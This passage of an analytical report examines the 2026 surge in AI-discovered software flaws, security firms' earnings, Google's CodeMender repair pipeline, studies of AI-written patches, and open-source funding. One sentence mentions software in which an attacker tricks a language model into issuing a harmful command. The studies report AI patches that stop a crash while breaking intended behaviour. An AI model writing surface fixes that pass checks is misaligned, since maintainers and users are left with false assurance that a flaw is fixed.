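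Griffin's *Qualys Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) gives the Qualys figures, and Johansen's *Tenable Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) gives those for Tenable. StockStory's *Rapid7 (NASDAQ:RPD) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q2 CY2026, Stock Soars* (2026) reports Rapid7's fall in sales. Rapid7's revenue in the following quarter was $212.4 million, according to Wilder's *Rapid7 (NASDAQ:RPD) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.14 EPS* (2026). That was above the company's $209 million forecast but less than 1% higher than in the previous quarter.

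Revenue can be slow to reflect new demand because these companies mainly sell subscriptions and record the money gradually over each contract. Recurring revenue makes up 95% of Tenable's total, so a rush of new customers in September would have had little effect on that quarter's revenue. Billings, the amounts a company invoices, respond sooner. Qualys's current billings grew 14%, compared with 16% in the previous quarter, and the company's base case for the last quarter of the year was about 8%.

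Qualys's finance chief, Joo Mi Kim, said billings had beaten expectations mainly because of business with the US federal government. CISA's new patching deadlines for federal agencies may have contributed, but agencies also often hurry to spend what is left of their budgets before the government's budget year ends in September. Kim said several deals could easily have closed a quarter later, and that she had seen no material change in how long sales took or how often Qualys won them.

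Fortinet grew much faster, but its growth is hard to link to patching. Demand for its firewalls raised product revenue by 37%. Firewalls can shield unpatched systems, but companies also buy them when they expand their networks or replace old equipment. Riley (2026) reports in *Fortinet plunges 26% after-hours and takes Tenable with it* that Fortinet's chief executive, Ken Xie, attributed the broad demand partly to AI opening up new ways to attack.

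Fortinet raised its billings forecast for the third time in 2026, but investors had evidently hoped for more. Its shares fell by about 26% in after-hours trading on 28 October, a week after the PHP emergency. The shares had more than doubled since the start of the year, while the company's sales growth had slowed from 26% to 20%. Tenable's shares also fell, although its results had beaten forecasts, and shares in three other large security companies fell by 6% to 7%. Share prices depend on investors' expectations as well as on events, so neither the earlier rise nor the fall is a useful measure of how many systems remained unpatched.

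### Alarm without immediate purchases

Tenable's co-chief executive Steve Vintz said that during the emergency over the PHP2Shell flaws, customers sent up to five times as many prompts as before to Hexa AI, the company's AI system for finding and fixing security problems. Tenable wrote new checks overnight so that its scanners could recognise the flaws, and its online briefings drew unusually large audiences. This is good evidence that security teams were worried and had urgent work, but Vintz said it was too early to tell how the emergency would affect Tenable's business.

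Sumedh Thakar, who runs Qualys, said that well-known flaws lead to more conversations with customers but usually not to immediate purchases, because an organisation often has to change its procedures and involve its IT department first. Sales figures are therefore a poor test of AI Weekly's headline, since an organisation could be overwhelmed by patches for months before it buys anything.

Thakar also came closest to reporting an actual delay. He said the biggest obstacle to faster patching was "lack of confidence in operational outcome", meaning that customers hold back patches because they fear something will stop working. If he is right, more staff or a better ranking of flaws won't speed up patching much unless organisations also have evidence that the patches are safe.

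Qualys stood to benefit from this diagnosis because it had just introduced TruConfidence, which monitors systems after a patch and analyses failures. To support its case, the company reported that customers had used its software to install more than 180 million patches over 12 months, and that 60% of these installations ran without human involvement, up from 30% a year earlier. Customers reversed fewer than one in 8,000.

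Even at that rate, a large organisation would see failures regularly. One that installs ten patches on each of its 10,000 computers every month makes 100,000 monthly installations, and could have to reverse about 12 of them. Those failures would be a nuisance on laptops, but a single one on a payment server could stop the business from trading, which helps explain why companies hesitate to install patches.

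The rate may also be lower than for patches in general, because customers probably automate the safest updates first and leave their most delicate systems to people. Some may also tolerate a minor fault or fix it another way, and the count would miss those cases. Qualys's figures are good evidence that organisations can install many routine patches automatically, but much weaker evidence about the old and complicated systems they are slowest to update.

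Tenable, like Qualys, was selling a response to the surge in flaws. On 8 September Tenable (2026) announced that it would add Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to its main product. Vintz told investors that the new feature would identify how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses to reach an important system, and recommend fixes to block that route. This could shorten the list of urgent repairs, or lengthen it if flaws that look harmless alone turn out to be part of a dangerous combination.

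### Matthew Prince's forecast

In October, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, told Reuters that he knew of more serious unfixed weaknesses in critical software and expected "busy months ahead", according to EconoTimes. He added that clearing out long-hidden flaws could eventually benefit the industry, despite the disruption in the meantime.

Prince is in a good position to know, because software makers sometimes warn companies like Cloudflare early so they can block attacks while users install a patch. He also stands to gain from the forecast, since Cloudflare sells that protection.

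His remark is about flaws that he says exist, unlike a risk factor, so it supports the view that serious known flaws were still waiting for a public fix. But he gave no number, and coordinated disclosure always leaves some known flaws unfixed for a few weeks or months, even when maintainers are keeping up. PHP and PostgreSQL both released unusually large sets of security fixes in November, which fits his forecast, but anyone following the monthly totals since May could also have predicted a busy autumn.

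## Can fixing catch up with finding?

Matthew Prince's hope that clearing out hidden flaws will benefit the industry assumes that people can eventually fix flaws faster than anyone finds them. That could happen if AI writes enough of the fixes, if companies pay enough people to review them, or if the old flaws run out. AI already writes many usable fixes, but people still have to review them, and companies can't quickly get more experienced reviewers by spending more. Old flaws will probably become scarcer at some point, though perhaps not in 2027.

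### How an AI repair system works

Google has run a free service called OSS-Fuzz since 2016. It feeds open-source programs huge numbers of unusual inputs and reports the ones that cause trouble. On 29 July, Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that Google had connected the service to CodeMender, an AI agent that writes fixes. The combined system works in five steps:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program, which gives the system a flaw it can reproduce.
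2. CodeMender receives the details of the crash and the source code, and explores several possible causes in parallel.
3. It writes a patch for the cause it settles on.
4. The system applies the patch in an isolated environment and checks that the program compiles, no longer crashes on that input and still passes its existing tests.
5. A Google engineer reviews the patch, and the maintainers receive it with the report and decide whether to use it.

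Google withholds the patches from projects that don't accept AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledged that many maintainers had received AI patches that took more time than they saved. Google's engineers review the patches to prevent this, but the company calls the review a temporary measure for the test phase. If Google drops it, maintainers will have to catch the bad patches that its engineers catch now.

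So far the service covers only memory errors in programs written in C and C++. These suit automation because a crash is a clear signal that the flaw is still there. Czarniak explains in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (2026) that other kinds of flaw have no such signal. For example, whether a junior employee should be able to open a customer's payment records depends on the company's rules, which may not be written anywhere in the code.

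### Do the fixes work?

A patch can pass all of Google's automatic checks and still be wrong. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested how often this happens. They collected 112 bugs that developers had already fixed in 84 open-source projects. An AI agent then wrote its own patch for each bug, using the faulty code and a description of the bug.

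The researchers then ran the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. These tests check whether the program behaves as its developers intended, both on the input that used to crash it and on similar inputs.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the developers' added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
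| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those 101 failed the tests the developers added. Six of the 112 patches broke something the older tests covered.

A bug in PHP shows how a patch can stop a crash and still do harm. PHP has a function that lists the values between two end points, and it crashed when given one unusual combination of end points of different types. A programmer could stop the crash by making the function reject end points of mixed types. That patch would pass PHP's older tests, but it would break any website that relies on mixing a number with text that contains a number, which PHP deliberately allows.

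The 61% may underestimate how many patches are usable, because a patch can be safe without matching the developers' design. It may also be too high, because the bugs and their fixes were public and the models could have seen them in training. Models newer than Opus 4.7 are now available and would probably do better, given the improvement across the three models tested.

Better bug reports don't solve the problem. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 readable code that triggered each bug in Go programs, the code mostly helped the model block that particular exploit. The share of crashes the model stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' added tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

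*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the same tendency in other systems. Unless an AI agent has strong clues about where a bug comes from, it tends to make shallow edits that hide the failure. Experts who read the patches noticed differences in quality that automated tests had missed. According to the paper, though, developers who know the code well also often fix the symptom and miss the cause. PHP's incomplete repair of PHP2Shell is a recent example, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a programmer who never makes mistakes.

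AI did worse at patching flaws in software built around a language model, where an attacker might trick the model into issuing a harmful command. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), an average of 72.3% of the AI-written patches passed the security tests or the functional tests, but not both.

### How many do maintainers accept?

The largest set of real decisions comes from *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into their code or reject. The researchers found 675 security-related pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects by August 2025. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) reports on a smaller set that its researchers sent to Linux after an AI system found defects in Linux.

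Two makers of repair tools have published how many successes they had but not how many attempts they made. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives early results from OpenAI's Patch the Planet, for which the firm supplies the engineers. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reports Google DeepMind's figure for CodeMender's first six months.

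| Source | Changes proposed | Changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 | 354 (52%) |
| *Agentic Model Checking* | 42 | 14 (33%) by 23 November 2026 |
| Trail of Bits | Not given | 37 by 22 June 2026 |
| TechRadar, quoting Google DeepMind | Not given | 72 by October 2025 |

These figures only approximate the acceptance rate for AI-written security fixes. Of the 675 pull requests, maintainers closed 219 without merging them, and 102 were still open. Maintainers merged 62% of those they had decided on. Some of the 219 may have been good, since common reasons for rejection included missing tests and discussions that went quiet. The agents were more than a year older than those of late 2026, and not every security-related change repairs a flaw.

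The Linux paper doesn't make clear whether AI or people wrote the 42 fixes, and some of the other 28 may still be waiting for review. Trail of Bits' 37 merged changes include new tests and security tools as well as repairs.

AI-written changes can also add flaws. Rabbi and colleagues scanned the code before and after each of the 675 changes, and 104 of them (15.4%) introduced at least one weakness that the scanner flagged. Scanners give false alarms, so the true share is probably lower. More than a third of the warnings were about inefficient text-matching patterns, which can let an attacker slow a program down. Maintainers merged many of the flagged changes.

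These results support Haas's objection that people must still review every fix, and that those people "have not gotten any smarter between 2025 and 2026". Reviewers have to read the bad patches as well as the good ones because they can't tell which is which beforehand.

Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on each AI-written patch and rejects a third of them, roughly the failure rate among Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches. Each accepted fix takes an hour and a half of review. If a colleague would need four hours to write a correct fix and the reviewer an hour to check it, using AI saves three and a half hours. If the colleague would need only ten minutes, with the same hour of review, using AI takes 20 minutes longer. These times are invented, but AI may slow down trivial repairs like PostgreSQL's because reviewers also spend time on the patches they reject.

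Haas's objection would be much weaker if maintainers could trust automatic checks enough to read only a sample of the patches. That would be reckless while one in three patches that appear successful fails the developers' own tests. If that rate falls to one in fifty for the next models, some projects may reasonably try sampling for their less sensitive code.

### What the EFF asked for

Two days after the emergency PHP patches, Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights non-profit, argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that open-source projects need more money and people, and that "corporations should be contributing both." His reason was that much of the web runs on PHP, which a small number of volunteers maintain in their free time. According to Goodtech's *Failles générées par l'IA*, a French report on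 Quintin's post, the EFF wants large companies to pay directly for maintainers' working hours.

Quintin's account of PHP leaves out its paid staff. Besides its director, Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation has 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. His general point is stronger, because nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two poorly paid maintainers, according to a report described in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026). AI also gives maintainers more work even when it finds no flaws, because programmers use it to write more code, which somebody has to review. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports this warning from writers at the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for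 computer scientists.

Companies have a weak incentive to fund PHP, since each gets the same free software whether it contributes or not. A company may do better to spend its money on protecting its own servers, even if they would all gain from PHP being well funded.

### What companies and governments have paid for

The PHP Foundation's fundraising page lists about 800 backers at $5 a month or more and about 70 supporters at $100 or more. If all of them still gave the minimum, they would contribute roughly $11,000 a month, or about $135,000 a year, which might pay for one experienced engineer. Some donors give more, and the Foundation also has larger sponsors and grants, but small donations alone can't pay for a security team.

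Most of the larger programmes began before the EFF's appeal:

- Akrites is a joint effort to repair flaws in critical open-source software. Its open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase among the participants.
- Alpha-Omega, the fund that pays for PHP's full-time security engineer, has made more than 70 grants since 2022.
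- In Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, the company promised money through Alpha-Omega and a related foundation to help maintainers get fixes to users as well as find flaws.
- On 25 September the OpenJS Foundation, which supports the JavaScript programming language, started an industry-backed fund for rewards to people who report flaws, work on CVE records and support for maintainers.
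- On 22 October, the day before the EFF's post, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency agreed to fund research on how Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, handles its flaws.

Anthropic's $35 million in August was in credits for its own models. Maintainers can use the credits to help draft and check fixes, but not to pay their living expenses.

The new programmes had not relieved the pressure by November. Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation, said "We're running on fumes" about two months after the foundation launched its fund (Politico Europe, quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*, 2026). Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, was pessimistic about new money even after the October emergency and worried that people wouldn't care enough to do anything. Both raise funds for their organisations,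 so they have reason to stress the need, but Adermann would also have had reason to announce a large new donor if there had been one.

### Can money supply reviewers quickly?

PHP's emergency repair is the best evidence that money helps. People could work on it full-time because the Foundation paid them, and the PHP Architect podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* credits this funding with preparing PHP for the emergency. That is a fair description of the last ten weeks, but not of the two years before, when more money would have eased the staff shortage without settling which repair to choose.

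A project can probably add review capacity fastest by paying people who already know its code to work more hours. If PHP's 14 contractors work half-time on average, which is a guess, paying them all to work full-time would add the equivalent of seven full-time people without training anyone. Some would refuse because they have other jobs, and not all are qualified to review security fixes.

Donations don't free up time for experts who already have full-time jobs in the field. Haas, for example, is a senior engineer at the data company Databricks. A donation to PostgreSQL wouldn't give him more hours, but his employer could let him spend more of his working time on review. So it makes sense that the EFF requested people as well as money.

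Outside engineers can take over part of the work. A project that Trail of Bits selects for Patch the Planet gets one engineer for a week, who looks for bugs, writes fixes and improves the project's security tools. The maintainers should also have fewer false reports to read. But a week is too short for the engineer to become one of the few people the project trusts to approve changes, so the maintainers still have to review the engineer's patches, and their queue could get longer for a while.

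Money could also make each repair less work. The German-funded research, described in OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*, will sort flaws in Node.js by risk and test whether the project can fix some of them in public, through its normal process. More people could then help with a repair, as with curl's less serious flaws, but attackers could also learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

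Extra money could therefore increase repair capacity within months, mostly by freeing up people who are already qualified. It is much less likely to double the number of experienced reviewers in a year, the time in which reported flaws quadrupled.

### Will the old flaws run out?

Talos expects the surge to level off. In October its researchers compared AI-found flaws with format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for displaying data. According to Hinton, researchers first recognised this type of flaw in 2000. They found more each year until 2005, and fewer after that. Talos expects AI-found flaws to follow a similar curve, because AI will work through the limited amount of old code and can check new code before release.

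The comparison has weaknesses. Format string flaws are a single type of mistake with a recognisable pattern, and developers built warnings for it into programming tools. AI models find many types, including some that depend on how distant parts of a program interact. If AI discovery took as long to peak, counting from the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would not peak until 2031.

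Eisentraut is cautiously optimistic about PostgreSQL's new features, because programmers working on later versions know from the start how strict AI-assisted review has become. He thinks AI-assisted fuzzing will probably have to become part of feature development, so that developers find the strange combinations that fail before they accept the code. He expects the problem to resolve itself in future versions, unless AI review keeps improving at its current rate.

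That exception matters a lot because a feature that passes every check in January could fail a better model's check in August, and the developers would again face a long list of bugs shortly before release. Eisentraut had said a few months earlier that version 20 might contain only bug fixes, but the shortage of new features came one version sooner.

New search methods do find flaws that older ones missed. *Agentic Model Checking* combined AI with model checking, a mathematical way to look for situations in which a program fails. It found 51 defects in six projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing continuously. However, 32 of these were in u-boot, which starts up many small devices and had joined OSS-Fuzz only that year. The other five projects had 19 between them. This fits Talos's view that well-searched code has fewer flaws left to find, but it also shows that some remain.

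Haas is the most doubtful of the three. PostgreSQL's oldest code is about forty years old, and AI now easily finds bugs in it that people missed for decades. He asked how the project would ever catch up and still develop new features, and answered, "Right now, I'm not sure." He agrees with Eisentraut that AI will quickly find mistakes in new code, perhaps within hours. Today's programmers are therefore less likely to leave their successors another forty years of hidden bugs, but this doesn't help with the existing ones.

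A simple model combines these arguments. Suppose existing software contains 200,000 flaws that today's AI can find, and people find 5% of the remaining ones each month, starting with 10,000 in the first month. If no new flaws appeared, the monthly number would fall to about 5,400 after a year. If new code added 3,000 flaws a month, it would fall only to about 6,800 over the same period and eventually settle at 3,000.

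Now suppose that after a year a better model can find another 100,000 old flaws that earlier models missed. The monthly number jumps to about 11,800, higher than at the start. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that Talos can be right about any one generation of AI models and still be wrong about the next few years. The surge ends for good only when models stop improving at this task, or when so few flaws remain that even much better models find few.

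Better models should also write better fixes. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of patches that passed the tests developers had added rose by 17 percentage points. If repair improves faster than discovery, the next generation of models could shrink the backlog even while finding more flaws.

### What to expect in 2027

Talos, Eisentraut and Haas have given no numbers for 2027, so this report has to infer them from their views. The table compares possible 2027 totals of CVE records with the roughly 124,000 that 2026 is on course to reach.

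| Monthly CVE records in 2027 | Total for 2027 | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the 2025 average of about 4,000 | 48,000 | −61% |
| An average of 10,300, between the levels of July and August 2026 | 124,000 | No change |
| Steady at the October 2026 level of 17,000 | 204,000 | +65% |
| Rising by 1,000 every month from October 2026 | 306,000 | +147% |

If vulnerability numbers level off, 2027 would still be a record year, because most of 2026's growth came in its second half. If Talos is right that the peak will come soon, the 2027 total could be anywhere from about 124,000 to 204,000. Even then, a fall to 2025 levels would be surprising, since format string flaws took years to decline.

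Haas wrote only about PostgreSQL, but if most old software is in the same position, the monthly number will stay high or keep rising, and the total will be above 200,000. Eisentraut's expectation has little effect on the total because it concerns new features in one database. If Eisentraut is right, PostgreSQL 20 will have fewer late withdrawals than version 19, which anyone can check in the autumn of 2027.

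The latest figures slightly favour Talos. At the pace of its first three weeks, November would end with about 17,500 records, hardly more than October. In each of the previous three months, the number rose by more than 2,000. One month is very little evidence, though, and the organisations that issue the records may just have reached their processing limit.

A lower count of CVE records in 2027 wouldn't necessarily be good news either. Software makers often publish a record only when the fix is ready, so the count could fall because old flaws are running out or because maintainers are falling further behind. If the number of unpatched reports on Anthropic's dashboard fell too, maintainers would probably be catching up.
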